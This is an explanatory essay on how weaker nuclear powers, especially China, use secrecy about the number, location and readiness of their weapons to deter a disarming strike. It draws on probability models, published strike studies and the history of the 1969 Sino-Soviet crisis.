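# Opacity as the Deterrent of Weaker Nuclear Powers

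## What does it mean to deter by staying hidden?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In the best-known case, the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of weapons and could count on many of them surviving any attack. Smaller nuclear powers have rarely had that assurance. China for several decades, and North Korea and Pakistan in part, have relied on keeping a stronger rival unsure how many weapons they have and where they are, which is cheaper than building a large arsenal. Opacity is a state's deliberate withholding of the number, location, readiness or type of its nuclear weapons. It works only while the rival cannot discover what is being withheld, which explains the interest in AI-fused sensing. This technique uses machine learning to detect objects in data from many sensors and combine the results into tracks.

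### Surviving a first strike

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. China has sought a credible one for decades (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A counterforce strike, which targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens that capability. A counterforce strike meant to destroy every weapon is called a disarming strike. A less ambitious attacker may settle for damage limitation, which means destroying weapons before launch or intercepting them to reduce the harm from retaliation.

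Destroying most of an arsenal protects an attacker far less than destroying all of it, because a single warhead does so much harm. An attacker that destroys nineteen out of twenty 100-kiloton warheads may still lose the middle of a city. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) considered a warhead of this size, which was near the bottom of the range in the superpowers' arsenals at the time and about eight times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its blast and fire would destroy about 50 square kilometres, an area that holds about 100,000 people in a typical large city.

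Figures like these underlie minimum deterrence, the view that a small force able to destroy a few cities is enough to deter nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) includes a memorandum in which Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, rejected a version of this view based on submarine missiles. Wohlstetter (1959) had already warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence is not automatic when both sides have nuclear weapons, because the weapons have to be able to survive an attack.

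A weapon can survive because it is hardened, it is one of very many, it moves, or the attacker does not know where it is. Hardening usually means a silo, an underground launch tube that engineers rate by the shock-wave pressure needed to destroy it. Scientific American (1983) gave a figure of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch for the silos of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But a silo cannot move, and it offers less protection as the other side's missiles grow more accurate. Large numbers give the attacker too many targets to be sure of hitting them all, though no single weapon is safe. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, can leave the spot the attacker has aimed at.

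States combine these protections. The Chinese scholar Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, describes missiles in underground facilities and missiles placed behind or between mountains so that the terrain blocks a direct hit. An attacker who cannot reach a missile in a tunnel may still be able to collapse the entrance and trap it inside.

A surviving missile is also useless if nobody with authority to fire it survives. One remedy is predelegation, which gives commanders advance authority to launch under stated conditions but loosens political control.

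### What a state can hide

A state can conceal how many weapons it has, where they are, how ready they are, and which of its missiles carry nuclear warheads. It can reveal one of these and keep the others secret.

An attacker who does not know how many warheads a country has can never be sure of having destroyed them all. But the number is hard to hide completely, because outsiders can estimate how much bomb material the country has made. Wu made such an estimate for China, assuming 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per warhead. China's estimated stocks of 1.8 tonnes of plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium would be enough for 450 and 640 warheads, respectively. Allowing for a large reserve of material, Wu estimated that China had 200 to 300 warheads, at a time when some analysts put the number in the thousands.

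A state needs camouflage, tunnels and secrecy about its bases to conceal where its nuclear weapons are. Night and cloud once helped, but synthetic aperture radar on satellites or aircraft can image the ground in darkness and through cloud.

Readiness includes whether the warheads are on the missiles and whether the crews can fire them. Outsiders seldom have good intelligence on this, and Wu thinks they probably assume the worst, that any missile in the field works. Secrecy about readiness can make a force look more capable than it is.

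Weapon type is the hardest of the four to conceal safely. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, a literature review published by the British government, describes a scenario in which China bases conventional missiles beside nuclear ones so that a rival hesitates to attack either. It also describes the risk that the rival mistakes a conventional launch for a nuclear one and fires back.

Israel practises a different sort of opacity, leaving the very existence of its arsenal unacknowledged.

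### Doubt as a deterrent

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set out the idea of existential deterrence in "The Bishops and the Bomb", an essay in The New York Review of 16 June 1983. Writing about the two superpowers, he argued that as long as each side keeps forces that can survive an attack, no leader can suppose that he could disarm the other completely, and nuclear war remains deeply unattractive to both. Others soon relaxed the requirement that forces be survivable. According to Wu, Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1985 that nuclear forces need only exist to deter, because any armed conflict then carries some risk of turning nuclear, and leaders who know this take more care.

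Devin Hagerty set out the version of the argument that matters for weaker states in a 1995–96 article on the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. He held that a preemptive strike can be deterred by even a little first-strike uncertainty, which is an attacker's doubt that a first strike would destroy every weapon its victim could use in reply. South Asia was a hard case for this claim because neither country had declared an arsenal. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that writers often describe the nuclear signalling of 1990 as latent or non-weaponised deterrence. Hagerty saw the opacity as a source of stability, because planners on neither side could be confident that a first strike would succeed entirely.

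Fetter (1996), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, replied that no prudent leader should have such confidence, but that officers plan such strikes anyway. As late as 1961, the American military believed that a massive preemptive attack should allow the United States to prevail, even though it expected some Soviet weapons to get through. Fetter also noted that a rival that cannot see an arsenal may underestimate it and press harder in a crisis. Enthusiasm for preventive war among American officers fell sharply as the Soviet posture became less opaque, which counts against the idea that hiding deters. But the Soviet arsenal was also growing in those years, so the change may owe as much to its strength as to its visibility. Secrecy also excludes people who might catch mistakes. The Soviet units that moved missiles to Cuba in 1962 under great secrecy failed to camouflage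 the launch sites adequately.

Wu expects governments to err on the side of caution, because each sees its own weaknesses clearly and tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate. We can't tell from history which error is more common. No state has ever attempted a disarming nuclear strike, and Fetter was right that even ten crises that ended well would be poor evidence about a small chance of catastrophe. Still, the two arguments together suggest that complete concealment is unwise. The rival needs to believe that the weapons exist and work, without learning where they are.

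Goldstein's *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000) applies the idea of first-strike uncertainty to China, in a study that also covers Britain and France. Goldstein argues that China's weak force could deter a superpower because even the best-planned surprise attack might leave China able to inflict unacceptable punishment. Wu finds this too optimistic because an attacker might have some doubt but not enough to be deterred. Wu also criticizes Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's 2006 argument that the United States could disarm China, because it assumes perfect American intelligence. Wu asks how much uncertainty is enough to deter an attack. The answer lies somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and Wu declines to name a figure, though analysts can calculate what an attacker would have to know to disarm a force of a given size.

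### Assured and uncertain retaliation

Assured retaliation is a posture in which some weapons would survive a surprise attack and remain usable. Wu tests for this in the worst case, with no early warning and forces at their everyday level of alert. Under uncertain retaliation, weapons might survive but are not guaranteed to, and the attacker is deterred by its doubt. Wu judged China's posture to be uncertain retaliation, and a later modelling study by Wu, *Living with Uncertainty*, found China's ability to retaliate far from assured.

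Wu lists four routes to assurance:

1. Build so many weapons that the survival of any one of them hardly matters.
2. Build very quiet ballistic-missile submarines and keep at least one on patrol at all times.
3. Keep missiles in silos on constant alert for launch on warning, which means firing after incoming missiles show up on sensors and before they land.
4. Put missiles on mobile launchers and keep them moving at random.

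Poorer states often had none of these. Few countries can afford the bomb material and factories needed for a large arsenal. China had about 240 warheads when Wu wrote, before its expansion of the 2020s. Submarines protect a deterrent only if they are quiet, and American naval intelligence judged China's first two classes noisy.

Launch on warning requires sensors that can detect an attack within minutes, and a false alarm could start the war the policy is meant to prevent. It also gives leaders less time to think. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) explains that under China's older practice of delayed retaliation, leaders could wait to confirm a nuclear attack and determine its origin and size before deciding how to respond.

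The fourth route looks the most affordable, but Wu calls it very hard to follow in practice. Weaker states usually keep their launchers in garrisons and send them out only for training or in a crisis. Launchers also travel with other vehicles. A launch unit for China's DF-21 missile included six service trucks, and Chinese missiles could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand. Such a force depends on strategic warning, meaning signs that an opponent is preparing an attack. Tactical warning, which detects missiles already in flight, comes too late to disperse the launchers, so a surprise attack would find them still in their garrisons.

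Poverty is only part of the explanation. China could have raised its alert level but chose not to because, according to Li (2015) in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, a higher level might strengthen deterrence but would also raise the risk of accidental launch. China's policy of no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, also requires less of its forces. Li points out that China doesn't need a large arsenal for damage limitation or for reassuring allies. Reassuring allies is a heavy burden on the United States. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, reckoned that 5 percent credibility of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel safe. A state that protects only itself can aim for credibility closer to 5 percent.

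### Why the superpowers could afford openness

American and Soviet negotiators came to treat openness as stabilising. Under the START I treaty, each side gave the other the numbers and coordinates of its strategic forces, with site diagrams, and agreed not to use concealment that would impede verification. Their silos are visible on Google Earth. Because the two arsenals were roughly equal and each had thousands of warheads, neither side could disarm the other just by knowing where its forces were, and the disclosures helped each keep its fears in check. In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security*, Korda argues for disclosure more generally, because ambiguity about stockpiles and deployments invites worst-case assumptions that governments may act on.

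The same disclosures could be fatal to a small land-based force. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues argue that a weaker country gains nothing by revealing its weaknesses, and that revealing the positions of mobile launchers or submarines would undermine a second-strike capability. How much a country can safely disclose depends on the kind of force it has. Britain and France have small arsenals, but both can publish how many missiles they hold because they have what China lacked, a quiet submarine on patrol whose location stays secret whatever the published total.

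Relying on opacity does not require China to hide everything. In a later chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, Wu sorts possible disclosures by their effect. Exact numbers and storage sites would help a rival plan a disarming strike, and precise ranges and accuracies would help it design a war plan. The rough size of the arsenal would reveal too little to matter. News of a missile's flight test can even strengthen deterrence, because rivals learn from it that China has the means to retaliate. This fits Fetter's objection rather well, since the useful disclosures are those that stop a rival from underestimating the force.

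Chinese practice has been more guarded than this reasoning requires. The Diplomat's *China’s Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014) found that China officially disclosed less about its forces than any other permanent member of the UN Security Council. Chinese officials and their Western critics each put the most weight on the kind of openness that is easiest for their own side. Chinese officials say that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities, and that China's no-first-use policy makes its intentions unusually clear. The usual Western reply is that a government can change its intentions overnight but needs years to change its arsenal.

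Secrecy hurts China as well. Wu concedes that it has led some foreign scholars to believe China has far more weapons than it does, and to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. Li, whose views Wu reports in the same chapter, expected that as Chinese weapons became more survivable, their safety would depend on hiding their locations, and China would no longer need to hide how many it had. Li added that high-resolution commercial satellite images had already made some methods of concealment pointless.

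## How much must an attacker know to disarm a small arsenal?

If a country has twenty mobile launchers, an attacker must destroy all of them to escape retaliation. Even an attacker with thousands of warheads and a very good chance of destroying each launcher can have a poor chance of destroying all twenty. Wu argues that an attacker's doubt deters only if there is enough of it. Probability theory shows how much doubt remains at a given level of knowledge, but not how much is enough to deter.

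### The cost of one miss

Suppose a country has n launchers and its rival has a probability p of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is pⁿ. The expected number of survivors is n(1−p).

At p = 95 percent, the rival misses only one launcher in twenty. The results for three invented forces are:

| Launchers | Expected survivors at p = 95% | Chance that none survives at p = 95% | p needed for 90% confidence that none survives |
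|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 98.95% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 99.47% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 99.89% |

To be 90 percent confident of destroying every launcher, an attacker must have no more than about a 1 in 95 chance of missing each one if the country has 10, 1 in 190 if it has 20, and 1 in 950 if it has 100. In each case, the expected number of surviving launchers must be no more than about 0.1.

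These requirements are hard to meet because p depends on five steps all succeeding. A sensor has to detect the launcher, an analyst or a program has to distinguish it from a lorry or a decoy, its known position has to stay current, and a weapon has to reach it and then work. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, p is only about 95 percent.

Silos are easier, because the attacker knows where they are and only has to hit them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. One warhead for each of 200 silos would leave 20 survivors on average. If warheads succeed or fail independently, two per silo would leave an average of 2 survivors, and three would leave 0.2. The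 chance of destroying all 200 silos would be only about 13 percent with two warheads per silo and 82 percent with three.

An attacker with a large arsenal can make up for imperfect weapons by sending more of them, but not for failing to find a launcher. *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) puts the American stockpile at 5,244 warheads and the Chinese one at 500, and argues that changing either number by half would make little difference to how well Chinese weapons survive. American knowledge of their locations matters more. This is a fair point about the share of the force that survives, but the number of survivors still grows with the size of the force. For this reason, Lieber and Press warn that cutting arsenals leaves a disarming strike with fewer targets to destroy.

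### Mistakes that apply to every launcher

The formula pⁿ works only if misses are independent, and in a real attack many would not be. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, analysed this problem for a Soviet strike on America's 1,000 Minuteman silos with two warheads per silo. Some errors vary at random from one missile to the next, and these average out over 2,000 warheads. Other errors affect a whole group of warheads at once, so those warheads tend to hit or miss together. If Soviet maps placed one silo 20 metres south of its true position, they would probably misplace its neighbours as well. Errors in the model of the earth's gravity, or in the forecast of winds over the missile field, would also affect many warheads at once.

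Peacetime tests can remove only some of this doubt. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so an attacker who underestimated the strength of one silo's concrete door would probably underestimate all of them. In the standard calculation, the Soviet Union destroyed 72 percent of the silos. Bunn and Tsipis found that this would fall to 68 percent if the silos were 20 percent harder than expected. It fell to 45 percent if accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo hardness all turned out badly for the attacker and the first explosions disrupted the second wave of warheads.

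For hidden launchers, the worst shared error is a type of hiding place that the attacker doesn't know exists. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a country keeps some launchers in ordinary-looking warehouses that the attacker has never thought to watch. The attacker's confidence in a disarming strike then cannot exceed 90 percent, even if its sensors are perfect everywhere else. If p is 99.9 percent for each of 20 known launchers, its confidence is about 88 percent. Better pictures of the known sites would barely help, so the attacker needs a different kind of evidence, such as a report from an informant who has seen the warehouses.

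Secrecy about the size of an arsenal makes the attacker's task harder. The formula treats n, the number of weapons, as known, but without a firm count a rival can't tell whether it has found them all.

Shared weaknesses can also help the attacker. Suppose that twenty launchers all depend on the same method of concealment, and that there is a 10 percent chance the rival has secretly found a way through it. If it has, it finds and destroys every launcher. Otherwise it has a 60 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, p, the chance of destroying a given launcher, is 64 percent, and 7.2 launchers survive. But the chance of losing all twenty is about one in ten, compared with about one in 7,500 if each launcher independently faced the same 64 percent risk.

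The average is 7.2 survivors whether the misses come singly or all together. A government that judged its safety by the average would overlook the danger that one discovery could expose all its launchers. It would do better to hide them in several unrelated ways, even if each were a little less effective. That costs money and makes the force harder to run. The government may also never learn that a method has failed, since a rival that has broken one has good reason to keep quiet.

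### How quickly a location goes out of date

An attacker who finds a launcher knows where it was when a sensor detected it. A launcher that then drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes can be up to 10 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. In that time the launcher could travel 20 kilometres, which expands the circle to about 1,260 square kilometres.

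Suppose one warhead can wreck an unprotected launcher within 3 kilometres of the explosion. An attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover the circle a launcher could reach in 15 minutes, and at least 45 to cover the half-hour circle. For twenty moving launchers, the half-hour figure rises to 900. Few countries could spare that many, so the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it may matter as much as the quality of the sensors.

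Terrain can cancel much of this advantage. A heavy launcher may be unable to leave the road. If only one suitable road runs straight through the 15-minute circle, the launcher is somewhere along 20 kilometres of it, and four of these warheads would cover the whole stretch. If launchers can fire only from sites surveyed beforehand, as China's once had to, an attacker who has located those sites can watch or destroy them. An attacker can also use day-old location data against a launcher that stays parked in its garrison.

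The attacker could instead follow each launcher continuously, but would be most likely to lose one when one sensor hands it over to another. Li and Wu describe American designs from around 2000 for radar satellites that could each follow a moving launcher for more than ten minutes before handing it to the next satellite. If each launcher had to be handed over twice during a half-hour missile flight, tracking twenty launchers would take forty handovers. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of working, an invented figure, the chance that all forty worked would be about 67 percent. The weapons would also have to accept new aiming points in flight for the tracking to be useful.

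### Missile defence and the last few warheads

Surviving launchers still have to get their warheads past any defences. The United States has 44 to 64 interceptors for defending its own territory, according to Li and Wu, most of them in Alaska and California. If it fires four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors can engage 16 warheads. That is very few compared with China's whole arsenal, and American officials say the system is meant for countries such as North Korea. Li and Wu reply that it would face only the Chinese warheads left after an American first strike.

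A defence of this size can greatly improve the attacker's odds. If each of the four interceptors has an even chance of hitting, independently of the others, one warhead in 16 gets through. In the earlier example of twenty launchers with p at 95 percent, and with one warhead per launcher, the chance that no warhead lands rises from 36 to 94 percent. An attacker who wants 90 percent confidence needs a p of only about 92 percent. For a hundred launchers with p still at 95 percent, the chance that no warhead lands rises from 0.6 to 73 percent.

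But the four interceptors are even less likely to be independent than the launchers were. A decoy that fools one will probably fool the other three. If all four always hit or miss together, the chance that no warhead lands on the attacker in the twenty-launcher case is about 60 percent instead of 94. So most of the benefit depends on whether the defence can tell warheads from decoys.

Li and Wu explain how the United States might get better at telling warheads from decoys. A cheap decoy made from a light balloon needs to resemble a warhead only from the front if every radar is ahead of it. In 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy THAAD, an American missile defence system, in South Korea. Its radar would view Chinese warheads bound for America from behind, so China would have to disguise both ends of its decoys. The American system also has trouble combining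 data from its sensors. Radar measures distance well, whereas an interceptor's infrared sensor measures sideways position well. When both view the targets from the same direction, it is hard to use the radar's data to direct the interceptor to the right object. A radar planned for Hawaii would have viewed the targets from the side and eased the problem, but the programme had run into difficulties by the time Li and Wu wrote.

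China can counter each of these measures, though each response has drawbacks. A weaker state with twenty surviving weapons and good decoys may be in a better position than one with forty surviving weapons and no decoys.

### Wu's model of a strike on China

Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to China. Wu built a simplified nuclear exchange model, which estimates how many of the victim's weapons would survive a first strike and remain available for retaliation. The paper tests China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. It concludes that Chinese retaliation was far from assured against either opponent, even though their positions relative to China were very different.

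China's mobile long-range missiles are the hardest part to model. Wu assumes that China would disperse them to underground forward sites in a crisis and that American sensors would have several chances to detect them. Three independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would find seven in eight launchers on average. Many more would escape detection if the attempts were not independent, for instance because the same layer of rock or camouflage defeated all three.

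Wu concludes that China must have had a very low standard for deterrence, because its leaders relied for decades on a force that might not have survived an attack. They must have thought that a modest chance of retaliation was enough. *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar on the model, reports Wu's view that the force falls short by Western standards because of China's nuclear philosophy. That philosophy emphasizes the nuclear taboo, the widespread revulsion against using nuclear weapons, and places political control of the weapons above their survival.

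The model can't confirm this reading, because it estimates only what would have survived an attack, not whether Moscow or Washington ever wanted to attack or whether the remaining doubt stopped them. Chinese leaders may also have accepted a weak force because they could not obtain a better one. Wu does not treat the old standard as permanent. According to the seminar summary, American progress in counterforce and missile defence would probably oblige China to improve its weapons and, if necessary, build more.

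*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a later study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the model to the forces China had in 2025 and those it might have in 2035. China should expect none of its silo-based missiles to survive an American missile strike today. In 2035, after a large building programme, two or three might. Mobile missiles caught in their garrisons would be very unlikely to survive. If the force were on high alert and dispersed, at most 22 launchers would survive in the 2030s, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads.

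Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would still be a catastrophe for the United States. At four interceptors per warhead, 64 interceptors could engage only about 16 of them, so the other 14 would face no defence. But CSIS points out that advocates of a larger American defence want one that could stop an attack of about this size.

These estimates rest on assumptions that could fail in either direction:

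- The silo figures hold only if China waits for the warheads to land. If it fired its silo missiles on warning, the attacker would hit empty holes.
- The figure of 22 launchers depends on American sensors continuing to improve and on Chinese planners staying cautious about how many of their own warheads would work.
- CSIS counts almost nothing from China's submarines, which it judges too noisy to survive near American hunters, or from its bombers.

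Tunnels may be the largest source of doubt. CSIS treats the underground forward sites as vulnerable because the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites, or block access to them, with conventional weapons. Zhao, in an earlier study of a conventional American strike on China's shorter-range nuclear forces, submarines and bombers, found that robust underground facilities might protect them effectively. The two calculations cover different weapons and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if most dispersed launchers are in tunnels, a mistake about tunnels is a shared error of the kind Bunn and Tsipis described, and the number of survivors could be far below or far above 22.

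A count of surviving weapons also leaves out the forces the attack would require. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold back half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, and finds that a strike on China would then use up too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could take over some targets, but a war with China might already have depleted them, and they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inland. Aircraft and drones could wait for launchers to appear only if the United States controlled the airspace. CSIS finds China's force surprisingly vulnerable in theory but still calls damage limitation a very difficult mission.

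### An average is not a guarantee

With twenty launchers and p at 95 percent, the expected number of survivors is one. The chance of at least one survivor is 64 percent, and the chance of two or more is 26 percent. The expected number is an average over many attacks, but a government would attack only once and could not make up for an unlucky result with later attempts.

Bunn and Tsipis argue that a defender's analysts tend to assume the enemy's weapons will work well, because that is the prudent assumption for them, whereas an attacker ought to plan for the worst plausible outcome of its own strike. The same strike on the Minuteman silos destroys 72 percent of them on the expected figures and 45 percent on the unfavourable ones, and a careful attacker would plan around the lower number. Calculations by worried defenders, including many of those about China, are therefore weaker evidence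 of whether a rival would dare to attack than they seem.

How much confidence a leader needs also depends on what counts as success. Glaser and Fetter (2016) trace the American standard to McNamara, who defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Planners estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Later estimates that included fire as well as blast suggested that 40 such warheads could kill 20 percent of Americans. When Glaser and Fetter wrote, China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, with the destructive power of 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. By McNamara's standard, the United States could deny China assured destruction by eliminating only about half that force.

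McNamara chose a high threshold for losses partly because it strengthened the case against damage limitation. If the United States could not hold its losses to that level, it could not hold them lower. Glaser and Fetter warn against using the same threshold for China, because the stronger side might keep its losses below it and still lose tens of millions of people, which hardly anyone would call a success. They think the United States should give up trying to limit damage from China, mainly because the ability would bring little benefit and pursuing it carries large risks.

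The number of surviving launchers an attacker will accept can matter more than any improvement in sensors. Against the hypothetical force of a hundred launchers, with p at 95 percent, an attacker who insists on no survivors has a 0.6 percent chance of success, while one who accepts ten or fewer has a chance of about 99 percent. In peacetime, no sane government would attack if it expected ten nuclear explosions on its cities in return. But a leader convinced that the other side is about to fire all hundred missiles might find the same odds acceptable.

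## How did China deter with a force it knew was vulnerable?

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, but its leaders did not trust their ability to retaliate after a first strike until about 1984. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States attacked in those twenty years, although both had far larger arsenals and Moscow openly threatened to. Wu uses this history to estimate how much doubt is enough to deter, by finding out when each government began to believe that China could strike back and what weapons China had at the time.

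### The threats of 1969

China tested its first nuclear device on a tower and had no means of delivering it. In May 1965 a bomber dropped a bomb in the second test, and in October 1966 China fired a DF-2A missile with a live nuclear warhead. The DF-2A could reach American bases in Japan and a few Soviet cities in the Far East. Its crews needed fixed equipment to fuel it and then had to fire it within hours.

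When Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their shared border in 1969, China had two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 and DF-2A missiles, according to Wu. *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program*, an American intelligence estimate from about this time, credited China with a regional nuclear strike capability. But this was not a second-strike capability. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese weapons programme, had called the H-6 clumsy, slow and vulnerable to radar and missiles. He valued the DF-2 mainly for training troops and raising morale.

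The Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear attack that summer. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, urged unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Later that month American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean crews are preparing every aircraft at once. In September Victor Louis, a well-known KGB agent, hinted at such a strike in a London newspaper.

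Most of China's top leaders left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces on alert, including the strategic missile force, then called the Second Artillery. Wu wrote in 2013 that this was the only nuclear alert in China's history.

Neither side seems to have thought that Chinese nuclear weapons would deter the attack. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, recalled that Moscow did not fear them in this period. At a meeting in September, Premier Zhou Enlai warned his Soviet counterpart that China would resist a preventive war to the end, but did not mention nuclear retaliation. Shevchenko reports that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov took this threat of a long war on Chinese soil seriously. He thought that a large nuclear strike would mean world war, and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting.

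China began preparing for an attack before it had the bomb. According to *Peoples Republic of China*, a 1972 American defence intelligence report republished by the Federation of American Scientists, China's campaign to disperse and harden its military sites began in 1959. The report also records that five Chinese armies moved north towards the Soviet border in late 1969 and early 1970, the largest troop movement since the end of the civil war.

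American officials also thought China's deterrent was vulnerable. In August 1971, a month after his secret visit to Beijing, Henry Kissinger told the National Security Council that the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union but had some ability to disarm China.

### Twenty-five missiles

Foreign judgements changed with the DF-3. The missile's range of 2,650 kilometres put much more of the Soviet Union within reach, and its fuel could stay in the tanks, so it didn't need a fixed fuelling plant. China had deployed about 25 by the mid-1970s.

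Odeen (1973), in *China's Strategic Attack Programs*, summarised the latest American intelligence estimate for Kissinger. According to the estimate, enough Chinese missiles and bombers could survive to give China the beginnings of a credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. In the next year's estimate, in the State Department's *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974), American intelligence called this ability "modest but credible". Wu treats 1974 as the turning point, though Odeen's memo shows that opinion was already shifting a year earlier.

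The Soviet evidence is thinner. Soviet intelligence estimates are not available, so Wu relies on Viktor Stefashin, a Russian military scholar who wrote in 1994 that China had acquired a substantial nuclear force only in 1974. This is one scholar's retrospective view, and it describes the Chinese force rather than what Soviet leaders believed about it.

The DF-3 was poorly suited to surviving an attack. Its crews needed at least four hours to prepare a launch, because they had to raise the missile before fuelling it, and many service trucks travelled with it. Even so, to be 90 percent confident of destroying all 25, an attacker could have at most about a 1 in 240 chance of missing each one, if the misses were independent.

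Wu concludes that a government will believe a rival can retaliate if the rival's missiles can reach valuable targets, are mobile, and are hidden. The American documents give less support to mobility than to the other two conditions. Odeen reported that China kept its DF-3s at fixed sites, usually in deep tunnels. The 1974 estimate mentioned only signs that some later DF-3s might move between garrisons and field sites. Tunnels and camouflage probably did more than mobility to persuade the Americans that China could retaliate.

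Doubt about where the missiles were also widened the threat. According to the 1974 estimate, China's ability to deter the Soviet Union depended on Soviet fears for a few cities in Siberia and the Far East, and perhaps also on Soviet uncertainty about whether China had put DF-3s in its far west, within range of cities in the Urals. If so, China could threaten the cities in the Urals even if it had no DF-3s in the far west.

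The same estimate judged that China's ability to deter a nuclear attack would be marginal if the stakes were high. Wu bases the argument on the judgement that retaliation was credible, but the warning about high stakes matters just as much. Twenty-five missiles might have been enough to discourage a strike over a border dispute, but not a strike by a government that thought its survival was at risk.

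### China's own doubts

Until the late 1970s, most Chinese missile units could not fire without engineers from the defence industry or the test ranges. Chinese leaders knew this, and Zhou warned that the Second Artillery might become an empty shell, but foreign analysts could not easily see the weakness.

Much of the trouble came from the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976. The army named General Xiang Shouzhi commander of the Second Artillery in July 1967, but nobody told him, and the movement's activists denounced him 43 days later. The factory that made stabilising platforms for the DF-5, China's first intercontinental missile, produced seven platforms between 1971 and 1977, but five in the first half of 1978. Even in calmer years, the force could not operate its missiles for about six months after each cohort of experienced soldiers went home.

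The Second Artillery carried out its first independent launch in March 1977, with a single regiment and an old missile about to be retired. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping still described China's atomic bombs as few and symbolic, and said that the country's defence rested on its territory, population and experience of long wars. The force went on combat duty in 1984, and Chinese officials began to speak of an ability to strike back. By then China had about 110 DF-3s, eight longer-range DF-4s and two DF-5s, all liquid-fuelled. In Wu's later model, retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 was far from assured, so the officials' new confidence probably came more from competent crews than from certainty that the force would survive.

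Foreign governments credited China with a working deterrent about ten years before China did. Wu attributes the gap to foreign analysts' habit of assuming that any deployed missile works. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) describes American officials reasoning this way during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. American intelligence had found no nuclear warheads in Cuba, but McNamara argued that if there were warheads for the Soviet missiles there, the United States had to assume there were warheads for the aircraft too.

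But cautious analysts can also underestimate a rival. In the same crisis, the CIA saw Soviet cruise missiles on Cuba and took them all for conventional ones, but the Soviet Union had also sent nuclear cruise missiles and about eighty warheads for them. Analysts had seen only the conventional type unpacked and assumed the crates held more of the same.

Wu's account of Chinese opinion also conflicts with the 1974 estimate that Chinese leaders probably believed they could retaliate against the Soviet Union. The estimate was a guess from outside, while Wu uses Chinese memoirs and official chronologies, so Wu's account is more likely to be right. But some of those memoirs are by generals who rebuilt the force after 1977 and had reason to stress how bad things had been. Chinese leaders could also have doubted their own crews while believing that Moscow did not doubt them.

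If Wu is right, China's most valuable secret in the 1970s was that very few of its missile regiments could launch without help. Foreign officials knew roughly how many missiles China had, but those missiles would have been a much weaker deterrent if the officials had also known this.

It is odd that China tolerated such a weak force for so long. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), put China's arsenal at perhaps 75 warheads ten years after its first test and 151 in 1985, when Britain and France each had about twice as many. China's bombers had no shelters, and a first strike could have cut the radio links to its missile force.

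Fravel and Medeiros give two reasons why China kept a small, vulnerable force. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as a way to prevent nuclear attack and blackmail rather than to fight wars, and thought a small number that could survive would be enough. The army also lacked the expertise to work out a nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s, and intense secrecy limited how many officials could discuss one. China had enough bomb material for a larger arsenal, so the small number of warheads looks like a choice, but the poor missiles and untrained crews look more like effects of political chaos.

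Fravel and Medeiros also criticise an earlier scholar, Jeffrey Lewis, for inferring what Chinese leaders believed about deterrence from the size of their arsenal. The objection applies in part to Wu, who infers from the low alert level of China's missiles that its leaders thought uncertain retaliation was enough to deter.

### Hiding as a routine

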